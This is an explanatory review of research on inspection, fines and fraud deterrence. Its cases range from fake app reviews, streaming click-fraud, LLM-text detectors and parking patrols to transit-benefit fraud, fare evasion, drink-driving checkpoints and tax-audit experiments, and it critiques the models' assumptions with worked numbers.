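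The lender can still choose between frequent checks and severe penalties. If an applicant gains $800 by faking, the lender can combine p = 0.10 with stakes of $8,000, or p = 0.20 with stakes of $4,000. Among 1,000 honest applicants, the lender wrongly accuses 10 under the first combination and 20 under the second.

A profit-seeking lender prefers the first option because it pays for fewer checks and rejects fewer good customers. But suppose the harm to each wrongly accused person grows with the square of the stakes. The 10 people facing stakes of $8,000 then suffer twice as much in total as the 20 facing $4,000. A social planner who counts this harm may therefore prefer more checks and a milder penalty.

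If the harm is h × stakes²/2, the planner's best stakes are

√[2(sa + c) / (hsa)],

where s is the share of honest applicants, a is the rate of false accusations relative to detections, and c is the cost of detection. The gain from faking does not appear in this formula. When faking becomes more profitable, the planner should therefore check more often and leave the penalty unchanged, as long as the formula gives stakes within the legal limit. The lender instead always chooses the highest penalty the law allows. This adds to the earlier reasons for limiting fines, though the model leaves out appeals, which could reduce the harm from false accusations.

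### Buying a better ranking

The lender commits to its detection probabilities, but an app store can decide case by case whether to act on an alert. *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (Dery, Hermel and Jelnov, 2019) models a developer who can buy fake reviews and a store that earns a commission on the app's sales.

Suppose an app has a rating of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its income is proportional to its rating. Fake reviews raise the rating to 1. An honest app reaches 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays at 0.6. When an app reaches 1, the software wrongly raises an alert for 10% of honest apps and misses 10% of cheats. The store then decides whether to ban an app with an alert. A ban would end the app's income.

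If the store banned every app with an alert, an honest developer could expect a rating of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, counting a ban as zero. A developer who cheated could expect a rating equal to the software's miss rate, so the developer always cheats if that rate is above 78%. The developer also always cheats if the commission is worth more to the store than the damage to its reputation, because the store then never bans anyone.

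Otherwise, the developer and the store both randomise, as in the inspection game. In one of the paper's examples, the app's full income is 1, and the store loses 3 in reputation if it keeps a cheating app and gains 9 if it keeps an honest one. With a 30% commission, the developer cheats with probability 0.19 and the store bans the app after 19% of alerts.

Doubling the commission to 60% raises the probability of cheating only to 0.21. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 20% raises it to 0.31, and increasing the miss rate from 10% to 50% raises it to 0.29. In this example, better software therefore reduces cheating much more than a lower commission does.

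In Dery and colleagues' model, a higher commission increases cheating because the store loses more by banning an app, so the store bans only if cheating is more common. They suggest that developers cheat more to make up for the higher commission, but in their equations it takes the same share of income from cheats and honest developers, so it does not affect whether cheating pays better than honesty.

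### Fake listeners

Music services often use a *pro-rata* rule, under which they pool subscription revenue and divide it among artists by their share of all streams. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) models artists who decide how many fake accounts to buy. The service removes suspicious streams, so each account can play only a limited number of songs without detection.

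Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, artists receive $7 of it, and the average subscriber plays 500 songs. Each stream then earns 1.4 cents. If a fake account costs $12 a month including the subscription, a very small artist breaks even when the account can play about 857 songs undetected. If the service keeps the number of songs an account can play undetected below that, nobody buys fake accounts, even without fines.

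Cheating becomes profitable at a higher limit for popular artists, because fake streams reduce the value of their real ones. The least popular artists therefore start cheating first. For an artist with 20% of all streams, the limit is about 946 songs.

Yu also proves that total fraud is limited, because each extra fake stream lowers the value of every stream. But if each account could play 2,000 songs undetected, total streams could still reach up to 4.2 times the number of real streams, so about three-quarters of them could be fake.

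A *user-centric* rule removes the incentive for fraud by dividing each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber plays. A fake account that costs $12 then brings in at most $7. Yu proposes mixing the two rules so that services can keep some of the pro-rata rule and still prevent fraud.

### Editing text to pass a detector

Schools and academic conferences use software to detect text written by large language models (LLMs). *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models a writer who chooses how much work to give an LLM and how much to edit the result. The detector flags text if one feature, such as the frequency of stock phrases, exceeds a known threshold.

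A detector can lead some writers to use an LLM more. Consider a writer whose own text also contains enough stock phrases to trigger the detector:

| | Own text | LLM's text |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the ideas** | 10 | 11 |
| **Cost of writing** | 2 | 0 |
| **Loss from stock phrases** | 1 | 5 |
| **Cost of editing them out** | 3 | 5.5 |
| **Total without a detector** | 7 | 6 |
| **Total with a detector** | 5 | 5.5 |

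Without a detector, editing takes more effort than it is worth, and the writer is better off not using the LLM. Adding a detector and a severe penalty forces the writer to edit the text whether or not the LLM wrote it, and the LLM becomes the better choice. An even harsher penalty makes no difference, because edited text passes the detector.

Detectors can also make writing worse. If an LLM's ideas are better than the writer's but its text is hard to edit, the writer may use it less to avoid detection, and the weaker ideas may lower quality more than having fewer stock phrases raises it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector never increases LLM use if editing is impossible or if the feature it penalises improves the text, as polish does. Penalising polish can still lower quality, because some writers deliberately add typos.

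In the model, the detected feature increases when people gain access to an LLM and decreases once a detector is introduced. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Many more style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in any of eight earlier three-year periods. Writers may have started avoiding words that made their text sound like an LLM's, or newer LLMs may have used those words less. The data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

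Publicizing a high chance of getting caught can deter fraud, but publishing the exact rule for flagging text shows writers how to avoid being flagged. Dery and colleagues advise app stores with accurate software to publish its error rates. A store can do this without revealing what triggers an alert.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. They used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulating ratings has a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were low quality.

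*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) combined data on these products with a survey experiment on shoppers' beliefs about how common fake reviews are. Those beliefs were reasonable, but shoppers were poor at identifying which products had fake reviews. In a model fitted to the data, fake reviews cost consumers about $0.24 per purchase, or 1% of the median price. The estimate comes from simulating a market without fake reviews, so it does not show how many sellers would stop buying them if Amazon caught more.

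Amazon may have little financial reason to catch fake reviews. In the 2024 simulations, eliminating them and the mistrust they cause would slightly reduce its revenue. In a later version of the paper, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude instead that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but they still find that it has limited incentives to police them.

How visibly Amazon removes fake reviews also affects its revenue. According to a research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review, removing them quietly costs the platform the most revenue in the short run, because manipulators sell less and shoppers do not become more trusting. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince shoppers that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make this believable. Sellers would be harder to convince, because they can see how many of the reviews they bought are still online.

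## Simulations built on enforcement data

Jalota and colleagues applied their models to car parks at Stanford, shared-taxi stands in Mumbai and transit benefits in Washington. All three calculations combine recorded figures with an assumed rule for how users respond to enforcement.

### Parking permits at Stanford

The Stanford records cover nine parking lots from September 2022 to March 2023. They show when each patrol took place, how many citations officers wrote in each lot each month, and how many spaces each type of permit had. Jalota and colleagues treated the share of days with a patrol as a lot's current inspection probability. They set the inspection budget to the sum of these probabilities, so their plan uses no more patrols than the university already runs.

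The plan's objective is the university's permit income. The county gets the $45 fines, so the fines help the university only by making drivers buy permits. Any gain to the university is therefore money that drivers would otherwise have kept.

Nobody recorded how drivers react when patrols change, so the researchers tried two assumptions. In the *threshold model*, some drivers always buy a permit. The others are *strategic* and buy one only if the inspection probability exceeds the deterrence threshold, which is the permit's price divided by the fine. The table shows permit income as a share of what the university would earn if everyone paid.

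| Strategic drivers | Current patrols | New plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 85.5% | 90.2% | 4.7 points |
| **50%** | 63.8% | 75.6% | 11.8 points |
| **100%** | 27.6% | 51.2% | 23.6 points |

If all drivers are strategic, the new plan earns nearly twice as much as current practice. The other rows follow from this result, because drivers who always pay contribute the same amount under both plans. With 20% strategic drivers, for example, current income is 80% plus a fifth of 27.6%. In this model, current patrols do little better than visiting every lot equally often.

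In the *fitted model*, the share of drivers without a permit falls smoothly as patrols increase:

share without a permit = e<sup>−γσ</sup>.

γ measures how strongly drivers respond to the inspection probability σ. Jalota and colleagues chose γ for each lot and permit type so that the curve matched the citation rate at the current level of patrols. With these values, current practice earns 96.9% of the maximum and the new plan earns 98.7%. The difference is about $300,000 a year, or 2%, which implies current permit income of about $16 million.

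To represent a more strategic population, they also multiplied the citation rates before fitting the curves. Doubling the rates increased the new plan's advantage from 1.8 percentage points to 5.3, and multiplying them by five increased it to 8.7.

When few drivers are strategic, the algorithm beats current practice only if it uses the citation data. Jalota and colleagues tested the plan designed for the threshold model, which assumes that every driver is strategic, in the fitted model. Current patrols earned more than this plan at low citation rates and less at high ones.

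### One data point for each curve

Suppose officers visit a lot on 20% of days and 5% of drivers there have no permit. The fitted curve predicts that 22% would park without one if the university halved the patrols, and only 0.25% if it doubled them. But the same data could come from a lot where 5% of drivers forget their permits and everyone else always pays. In that case, changing the patrols would not affect permit income.

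The fitted model includes drivers who never buy a permit, for example because they make honest mistakes. But the curve also determines how many there are, and in this example that is fewer than one driver in a million.

Fitting each curve to a single point also favours current practice over equal patrols. Suppose officers visit lot X on 40% of days and lot Y on 10%, the lots are the same size, and 5% of drivers at each have no permit. The fitted curves imply that drivers at X respond much less to patrols. Under these curves, visiting both lots on 25% of days would raise the average share without a permit to 7.7%, while the best split, about 36% and 14%, would lower it to 4.1%. If the 5% are forgetful drivers who don't respond to patrols, the share would stay at 5% under all three schedules.

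The university had only the total number of citations for each lot, so Jalota and colleagues divided them among permit types in proportion to the number of spaces. As a result, every permit type in a lot has the same citation rate and the same curve, and a driver who should pay $35.68 for a visitor permit is as likely to pay as one who should pay $1.23. In the threshold model, by contrast, the price of the permit determines how often officers must visit. The assumption of equal citation rates matters because a few drivers who skip expensive permits cost the university more than many who skip cheap ones.

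Besides assuming that every space is always full, the simulation assumes that every driver who stops cheating buys a permit. Some might cycle to campus or park somewhere else instead. If half of these drivers did, the university would get only half the predicted gain.

The existing records include monthly citation totals and patrol dates, so each lot could supply up to seven data points instead of one if its patrol rate varied from month to month. Researchers could also fit the curves to data from some months and test the predictions on the others.

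The latest version of Jalota and colleagues' paper, from August 2024, reports no trial of the new schedule. A trial should be feasible. The schedule is supposed to cut lost permit income from 3.1% of the maximum to 1.3%, and officers with licence-plate cameras could look for a change of that size during ordinary patrols.

### Simulated queue-jumpers in Mumbai

The Mumbai simulation uses 448 real stands, but Jalota and colleagues drew the number of potential queue-jumpers and the benefit from fraud at each stand at random from exponential distributions. The inputs come from observations at one stand in the suburb of Kandivali West, where about 125 people arrived in an hour. About 80 of them were men, whom the researchers treated as the potential queue-jumpers.

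The paper describes these distributions as having "rate 80" and "rate 20". A rate of 80 normally means an average of 1/80, but the appendix makes clear that the averages are 80 people and 20 rupees. With these averages, deterring everyone in the city takes about 108 inspectors if the fine is 50 rupees, and about 17 if it is 500. With the standard meaning of "rate", less than half an inspector would be enough, even at the lowest fine.

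As described earlier, a revenue-maximising plan prevented far less harm than a plan designed for that purpose, especially when fines were high. Jalota and colleagues propose to narrow this gap with a contract. A government pays the police a share α of the value of the harm they prevent, and the police also keep the fines. The police then choose the patrols that maximise

fines + α × harm prevented,

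and the government is left with 1 − α of the value.

At a single stand, there is a simple rule for when the contract works. At the deterrence threshold, a queue-jumper's expected fine equals the expected gain from cheating, (1 − σ)d. The police lose this amount for each user if they inspect slightly more and the user starts to obey. In return, they receive a share of the harm that the user would have caused when no inspector was there, α(1 − σ)h, where h is the harm per queue-jumper. Deterrence therefore pays for the police when

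αh > d.

In the earlier example of three minibus stands, with a $90 fine and half an inspector, if each unit of harm is worth $100 to the government, the 40 users at stand B cause $2,500 of harm, or $62.50 each. They gain $30 each, so the police are willing to deter them once their own share exceeds 0.48. But the police have too few inspections to deter users at B and still collect the fines at A and C, so it takes a larger share to make them give up those fines too.

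| Share paid to the police | What the police do | Harm prevented | Most the government can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.48** | Collect fines at all three stands | $1,120 | $1,120 |
| **0.48 to 0.72** | Deter users at B, collect fines at A and C | $2,995 | $1,557 |
| **Above 0.72** | Deter users at B and C | $5,000 | $1,409 |

The best contract for the government pays just over 0.48. It prevents only 60% of the harm that the police could prevent, because preventing the rest would cost the government more than it is worth.

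Jalota and colleagues prove that a larger share never leads the police to prevent less harm. The government can therefore find a nearly optimal contract by trying evenly spaced shares. If the best share lies between two of these, the police prevent at least as much harm under the higher one, and the extra payment is at most one step times the total harm. The simulation used steps of 0.05.

### Where the 86% comes from

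In one Mumbai setting, the fine is 500 rupees and a queue-jumper who gains a benefit of d causes harm of d<sup>1.25</sup>, or about 42 rupees when d is 20. The government does best with a contract that pays the police half the value of the harm they prevent. The police then prevent about 86% as much harm as the greedy plan designed to prevent harm, compared with about 8% without a contract. After paying the police, the government keeps about 43% of the value the greedy plan would produce.

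The rule αh > d largely explains the result. With a share of one half and this formula for harm, deterrence is worthwhile wherever the benefit exceeds 16 rupees. Under the assumed distribution, these stands account for about 86% of total harm. The figure therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions about harm and benefits.

The result is sensitive to those assumptions. If the harm per queue-jumper equals d, the police have no reason to change their patrols for any share below 1, as Jalota and colleagues observe in the simulation. The choice of currency unit also matters. At a stand with the average benefit, the police switch to deterrence at a share of 0.47 if the formula uses rupees, but at 0.15 if it uses paise (hundredths of a rupee). The 86% is best treated as an illustration of how a contract can work, not as an estimate for Mumbai.

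Even with a contract, higher fines worsen the conflict at any given share, so Jalota and colleagues recommend low to moderate fines when the administrator seeks revenue. The number of inspectors hardly affected the proportion of harm that a contract recovered.

A cheaper solution is to send the fines to someone else, as at Stanford. If the police received no fines, even a tiny share of the prevented harm would give them a reason to choose the best plan for preventing it. With either approach, the government has to measure prevented harm, which is difficult because people deterred from jumping a queue leave no record. It could measure waiting times instead.

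### Transit benefits in Washington

US federal agencies in the Washington area give employees transit passes for commuting costs. In 2006 the passes were worth up to $105 a month. In *Federal Transit Benefits Program*, a Government Accountability Office report to the Senate, Kutz and Ryan (2007) described fraud in this programme. They found employees who sold their passes on eBay, and one who claimed $105 although his commute cost $54. None of the nine agencies they examined had a written policy requiring an official to verify commuting costs.

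To estimate the scale of the fraud, Kutz and Ryan identified about 4,000 headquarters employees who lived too close to work to be entitled to the maximum. About 19% of them may have claimed it anyway. These claims came to about $1 million a year, a quarter of everything the group claimed. Kutz and Ryan applied the same one-quarter share to the $70 million claimed at seven agencies and got a total of more than $17 million, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

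The November 2026 version of the benefits paper by Jalota and colleagues uses the $1 million, or $83,333 a month, as its benchmark. In the main calculation, each of 4,000 workers is entitled to either $50 a month, which is an illustrative guess, or $105. The fine for a false claim is $300, taken from the penalty for failing to declare goods at US customs. An audit costs $25, $75 or $125, roughly the average wage for one, three or five hours of work.

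They vary the share of workers entitled to each amount and present the costs in charts. If half the workers are entitled to $50, and up to 150 people may collude, their formulas give these monthly figures:

| Cost of an audit | $50 workers who claim $105 | Overpayments | Audit budget | Total cost | Saving against $83,333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$25** | 8% | $8,300 | $500 | $8,900 | $74,500 |
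| **$75** | 27% | $29,500 | $1,300 | $30,700 | $52,600 |
| **$125** | 54% | $59,800 | $1,300 | $61,100 | $22,200 |

Without audits, all 2,000 workers entitled to $50 in this model would claim $105, which would cost $110,000 a month. Jalota and colleagues find that the audit scheme costs less than the $83,333 benchmark for every mix of workers they consider. Its cost comes closest to the benchmark, at about $77,500, when audits cost $125 and about 35% of workers are entitled to the lower amount.

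### A benchmark that counts too much and too little

Kutz and Ryan counted the whole of each false claim, so their benchmark is not directly comparable with the model's overpayments. Claims of $105 a month by about 760 employees account for nearly all of the $1 million a year. If each employee was entitled to $50, the overpayment was only about $42,000 a month. Compared with that, the scheme saves about $11,000 a month if audits cost $75 each and loses about $19,000 if they cost $125. But the benchmark leaves out people whose inflated claims were below the maximum, and those who claimed passes and then drove to work.

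The 4,000 employees are also a poor match for the model's mix of workers. Kutz and Ryan selected them because none was entitled to $105, so in the model they would all be $50 workers. None could lie in equilibrium, because there would be no genuine $105 claims to hide among. In practice, an agency could stop these claims by comparing zip codes, which is how Kutz and Ryan found them.

The programme has changed since 2006, too. Government Executive's *OMB orders measures to limit abuse of transit benefit* (2007) reports that the White House budget office told agencies in May 2007 to take ten precautions. The model assumes an overstatement of $55 a month, but Government Executive's *Probe finds high risk of fraud in Defense transit subsidy program* (2007) reports that Defense Department auditors later in 2007 found an average of $42 among the nine of 14 sampled employees who had overstated their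 benefit.

The Washington Times (2010) describes a larger review in which about 5,000 of 41,279 participants (12%) had overstated their benefits, compared with the 19% that Kutz and Ryan found in their selected group. The overpayments came to more than half a million dollars, or a little over $100 for each participant who overstated.

The small audit budgets in the table depend on the administrator knowing how often each worker lies, an assumption questioned earlier. An agency without this knowledge could commit to auditing 16% of all $105 claims, just above the deterrence threshold of 55/355. If everyone then told the truth, it would carry out about 320 audits a month at $75 each. These would cost $24,000, less than the $30,700 in the table, and there would be no overpayments. The agency would need capacity for 640 audits in case everyone claimed $105. It would also learn from the audits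 how many claims were false.

### Users who could cheat but don't

The simulations give the largest gains when everyone who would profit from cheating does so, but the enforcement records behind them suggest that most such people don't cheat. At Stanford, citation rates imply that current patrols bring in 97% of the possible permit income. The threshold model predicts that they would bring in 28% if all drivers were strategic, and it matches the records only if about 4% are. With that share, the new plan would raise permit income by about 1%, or roughly $170,000 a year, instead of the $300,000 predicted by the fitted model.

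Kutz and Ryan concluded that employees in Washington could cheat without consequences. Yet about 81% of the employees who were not entitled to the maximum did not claim it. Some of them may have overclaimed by smaller amounts, but the assumption that everyone would lie without audits is too pessimistic for this group.

Simulations like these can show that a quick algorithm finds a much better plan than equal patrols, or that a contract stops working when the harm is too small relative to the benefit. They cannot test whether users respond to inspections as assumed, because they predict each plan's effect with the same rule used to design it. The Stanford plan would get the same score even if real drivers ignored patrols. Testing the assumption would require changing the patrols and counting how many drivers buy permits.

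## Experiments and inspection records

To test whether users respond to inspections as the models assume, researchers have to change the inspections or the fine and watch what people do. In a laboratory they can set both, and they know exactly what each participant gains by cheating.

### Theft and inspection in the laboratory

In the inspection game, a higher fine should lead to fewer inspections and leave fraud unchanged. Heiko Rauhut tested this with 196 students in Leipzig, in an experiment described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). Half the students could steal and the other half could inspect. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and gave each of them an inspector. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors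 spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if they caught a thief. Caught thieves kept their 5 points but paid a fine of 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half.

The deterrence threshold was therefore 5/6, or 83%, with the low fine and 5/25, or 20%, with the high one. Inspectors broke even when half the potential thieves stole, whatever the fine. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of rounds in both kinds of session.

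| | Low fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspections, predicted** | 83% | 20% |
| **Inspections, observed** | 48–64% | 31–56% |
| **Thefts, predicted** | 50% | 50% |
| **Thefts, observed** | 54–72% | 33–52% |

Theft fell, and inspections fell much less than the theory predicted. In an early analysis of these sessions, Rauhut estimated that the higher fine reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a fall of 63 points in inspections.

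The students did not behave like Becker's offenders either. With the low fine, inspections were so rare that theft was profitable on average, so anyone who cared only about money should have stolen in every round, but students stole about two-thirds of the time. With the high fine and an inspection rate of 40%, a student lost an average of 5 points, or 50 euro cents, per theft, so nobody should have stolen, but students still stole about two-fifths of the time.

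Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce these rates with simulated players who estimate the risk from their own past rounds. When the players always chose the better option, theft and inspection rose and fell around the equilibrium rates. The simulation came close to the students' behaviour when random noise had about as much weight in each decision as the expected payoff. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational, but acknowledge that the simulated results depend on the kind of noise they chose. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) also found that students learned slowly.

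The inspectors had very little reason to play well, since each of their points was worth 2 cents. When 65% of students stole, an inspection earned 3 cents on average, and when 40% stole, it lost 2 cents. The payoffs also make the theft rates hard to interpret, because they lead to a predicted rate of 50%, which students would also produce by tossing coins.

In a later experiment with 200 people, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) changed the inspectors' reward instead of the fine. In theory, a larger reward should reduce theft without changing the inspection rate. The experiment found less theft but also more inspections. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas in equilibrium they would respond only to their opponents'.

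### Rewarding people who comply

In the inspection game, paying users whom an inspector finds obeying the rules increases fraud. Suppose the administrator at minibus stand B pays a $10 bonus to every honest user she inspects. Inspecting an honest user now costs her $20 instead of $10, so inspections are worthwhile only if fraud is more common. In equilibrium, users cheat on a third of days instead of a fifth.

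*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested both fines and bonuses. Fines reduced non-compliance, as predicted. Bonuses affected compliance much less than the theory predicts, so the experiment gives little reason to fear that they will increase cheating much.

In another experiment, Nosenzo and colleagues let an employer and an employee play repeatedly, and the employer could decide whether to punish or reward. When she could do so only after an inspection, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well. When she could act without inspecting, rewards worked better than punishments, and employers who had both options used mainly rewards. An employer can act without inspecting because she still sees the results of the employee's work, whereas a parking authority has no such information about a lot that no officer has visited.

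### Ticket checks in Zurich and Edmonton

From 1993, Zurich's suburban trains ran without attendants, and inspectors checked tickets only occasionally. In June 2003, the operator put attendants back on all trains after 9 p.m. and had them check every passenger. In *Effects of Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, Killias, Scheidegger and Nordenson (2009) found a large and lasting fall in fare-dodging on those trains. Fare-dodging also fell during the day, when the attendants were not on board. Beyond a certain level, more checks did not reduce fare-dodging further.

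The daytime fall is the opposite of displacement. Passengers may have overestimated how far the new checks extended. Alternatively, someone who needs a ticket for the journey home at night may buy a monthly pass, which also covers the morning. The difference matters to operators because the second effect is possible only if they sell passes. The operator introduced the checks everywhere at once, so there were no similar trains without checks to compare against.

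Clarke, Contre and Petrossian (2010), in *Deterrence and fare evasion*, followed the light rail line in Edmonton, Canada, for 163 weeks. From 2005, the city had its transit security staff cover buses as well as the line, which left fewer checks on the trains. From early 2007, officers fined more of the people they caught and warned fewer.

A trip cost about 2 Canadian dollars and the fine was $110. If ridership stayed at its 2006 level of about 132,000 a week, the weekly counts give the following expected fine for a trip without a ticket.

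| Period | Passengers checked | Evaders fined when caught | Expected fine per trip | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan–Dec 2005** | 3.0% | 4.7% | $0.15 | 5.5% |
| **Dec 2005–Jan 2007** | 0.8% | 7.7% | $0.07 | 5.1% |
| **Jan–May 2007** | 1.2% | 34.9% | $0.45 | 5.3% |
| **May 2007–Mar 2008** | 0.8% | 71.6% | $0.62 | 4.2% |

Clarke and colleagues were surprised that evasion hardly changed, and suggest that riders didn't notice the new policy, which the head of transit security had deliberately not publicised. Another possible explanation is that the expected fine stayed below the deterrence threshold. Riding without a ticket saved $2 and the expected fine never exceeded 62 cents, so riders who cared only about money would have evaded in all four periods. This doesn't explain why about 95% of riders paid.

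Publicity might have reduced evasion if riders did not notice, but if they noticed and evasion was still worth the risk, publicity could have increased it by showing how small the risk was. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show which explanation is right or whether fines caused the fall from 5.3% to 4.2% in the final period.

### Drivers and fish sellers who adapt

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan let researchers assign drink-driving checkpoints at random. The trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Checkpoints ran from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood* entry on the trial. Some stations always used the most promising location, and others rotated among three locations.

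Banerjee and colleagues found that rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. These figures cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, and they include accidents anywhere in the police station's area. Drivers who took another road to avoid a checkpoint would usually still be in that area, so counting accidents only near the checkpoints might have made the fixed ones look successful.

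Drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded strategically. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* notes that taking another route stopped being the best strategy once the police rotated the checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues estimate from a model fitted to the data that the police should hold half their checks on roads that had less drink-driving to begin with. This resembles the earlier advice for two minibus stands with the same queue-jumpers.

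Fixed checkpoints may still have a small effect that the trial could have missed. The researchers also measured accidents and deaths, not how many people drove drunk. But the police wanted to reduce deaths, and drivers cannot hide an accident as easily as they can avoid a breath test.

Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak studied a similar problem among fish sellers in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September to let the stock recover. *Slippery Fish* (2021) reports their trial, in which inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably. The number of visits also varied. The researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake, so that illegal sales could be observed on days without an inspector.

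Visits were less effective when they were predictable, as in the models, and, more surprisingly, when they were frequent. Each visit gave sellers another chance to learn how inspectors worked and which excuses they accepted. Some sellers hid fresh hake or passed it off as fish they had frozen before the ban. The models assume that an inspector's chance of recognising fraud is fixed, so a higher inspection probability never makes fraud more attractive. In Chile, however, that chance fell as sellers gained experience. A campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September was almost as cost-effective as inspections, and the government later expanded it.

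### Threatened audits in Denmark

Tax agencies can tell people their chance of an audit directly. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, describes an experiment with the Danish tax agency. From a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, the agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that the agency would certainly audit the recipient, and others said that it would audit half of the people who received that letter.

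The earlier audits and the letters both increased the income that people reported themselves, and the letters that threatened a guaranteed audit had the larger effect. Neither changed the income that employers and banks reported to the agency. The audits had found almost no evasion on that income, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. This supports Sandmo's explanation for why evasion is rarer than the simple gamble predicts: most Danish taxpayers have little income they could hide.

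The letters arrived after the tax year had ended, so people could change what they declared but not how they had earned their income. The experiment therefore could not detect slower responses to strict audits, such as a taxpayer who might take more work in cash over several years. The audit probabilities of 50% and 100% are also far above ordinary rates. The results show that people respond to a clear threat, but not how they would respond if the agency raised its audit rate from 2% to 4%.

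### Patrol schedules for the Los Angeles Metro

Riders on the Los Angeles Metro could reach the trains without passing a gate, so the system relied on officers to check tickets. In 2012, Zhengyu Yin and colleagues presented TRUSTS, a program that schedules these patrols by modeling them as a Stackelberg game. The model assumes that riders know the inspection probabilities and compare the fare with the expected fine on their usual trip. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) also cites a 2024 design by Escalona and colleagues that picks each day's patrol schedule by lottery.

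Patrols on trains are harder to schedule than patrols in parking lots, because officers can reach a station only when a train takes them there. TRUSTS represents each station at each time as a point, and each train ride or wait on a platform as a link between two points. A patrol is a path through this network. The program chooses a probability for every link so that the total probability leading into a point equals the total leading out. It can then draw complete patrols that follow the timetable and give each link its planned probability, without listing every possible patrol.

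Officers who stopped to write a citation could miss their next train, and the rest of the day's schedule then no longer applied. Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues (2014) therefore built a version that gives officers a new instruction at any time and place. They tested it on the Metro and reported that officers who followed it found more violations than officers whose schedules were drawn uniformly at random.

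That comparison shows that the program helps officers find evaders, but TRUSTS was meant to deter evasion, and if it had deterred everyone, the officers would have found nobody. The assumption about riders also doesn't fully fit the system. According to a 2002 survey that Clarke and colleagues cite, about 6% of riders on the area's Metro Rail regularly avoided paying and accounted for about 40% of all evasion. Deterring a small group like this might take much more frequent inspections than deterring the average rider, or the group might not respond to fines at all.

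### Uniforms on Swiss buses

The Swiss bus company PostAuto sends out most of its inspectors in plain clothes and some in uniform. Wallimann and colleagues analysed 178,686 of its inspection records from 2025. They grouped the records by bus line, month, time of day and type of inspection, and counted how many passengers without a valid ticket the inspectors found per hour.

Inspectors in plain clothes made 0.61 detections an hour and those in uniform made 0.41. Part of this gap might be due to where they worked, because uniformed inspections were more common on lines through larger towns. The researchers therefore used a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that compares uniformed and plainclothes inspections under similar conditions. They estimate that a uniform reduces detections by 0.156 an hour, or about 26% of the average of 0.6. The estimated reduction was 0.34 an hour in the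 fifth of cases where it was largest and almost zero in the fifth where it was smallest.

Uniforms were not assigned at random, and only 7% of the grouped observations involve them. Some inspectors wore uniforms only because they had not changed clothes after a larger operation they had just taken part in. The method adjusts for 71 characteristics of the lines, such as population and earlier inspections, but not for the inspectors' experience or for local events. Also adjusting for each line's past detection rate hardly changed the estimate.

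Better enforcement can lead to fewer detections because fewer people break the rules. This is why fines at the minibus stands dropped to zero. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 riders a week and 5% have no ticket, so they catch 50 people. If the operator doubles the checks and the share without a ticket drops to 1%, inspectors check 2,000 riders and catch 20. The share without a ticket has fallen by 80%, but a manager who judged inspectors by their catches would think they had got worse.

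Wallimann and colleagues suggest that the missing 0.156 detections an hour may be passengers who saw the uniform and bought or validated a ticket. They support this with their finding of no significant difference in how many passengers the two kinds of inspector checked per hour. But some passengers may have got off and taken the next bus without a ticket, in which case the operator gained nothing from them. Comparing the number of checks could not rule this out, because a loss of one passenger every six hours would be far too small to notice.

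Even if all of these passengers bought a ticket, the uniforms would cost the operator money on the inspected trips. Wallimann and colleagues estimate that plainclothes inspectors bring in 14 to 16 francs more in penalties per hour than uniformed ones. If a ticket costs 4 francs (an invented figure), 0.156 extra tickets bring in about 60 centimes. Uniforms would pay only if each hour of visible inspection also led passengers to buy nearly four more tickets on later trips. That might well happen, since everyone on the bus sees the uniform, but it can't be checked with these records because they contain no trips without an inspector.

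This also limits the researchers' advice on where to use uniforms. They used a computer to find a simple rule that maximises detections per hour. Under this rule, inspectors would wear plain clothes in 91.8% of cases. The rule suits an operator whose goal is revenue, but an operator that wants passengers to pay would need to know how many travel without a ticket on all trips, including those without an inspector. It could assign uniforms to random lines for a few months, then use a separate sample of plainclothes checks to compare evasion across all lines.

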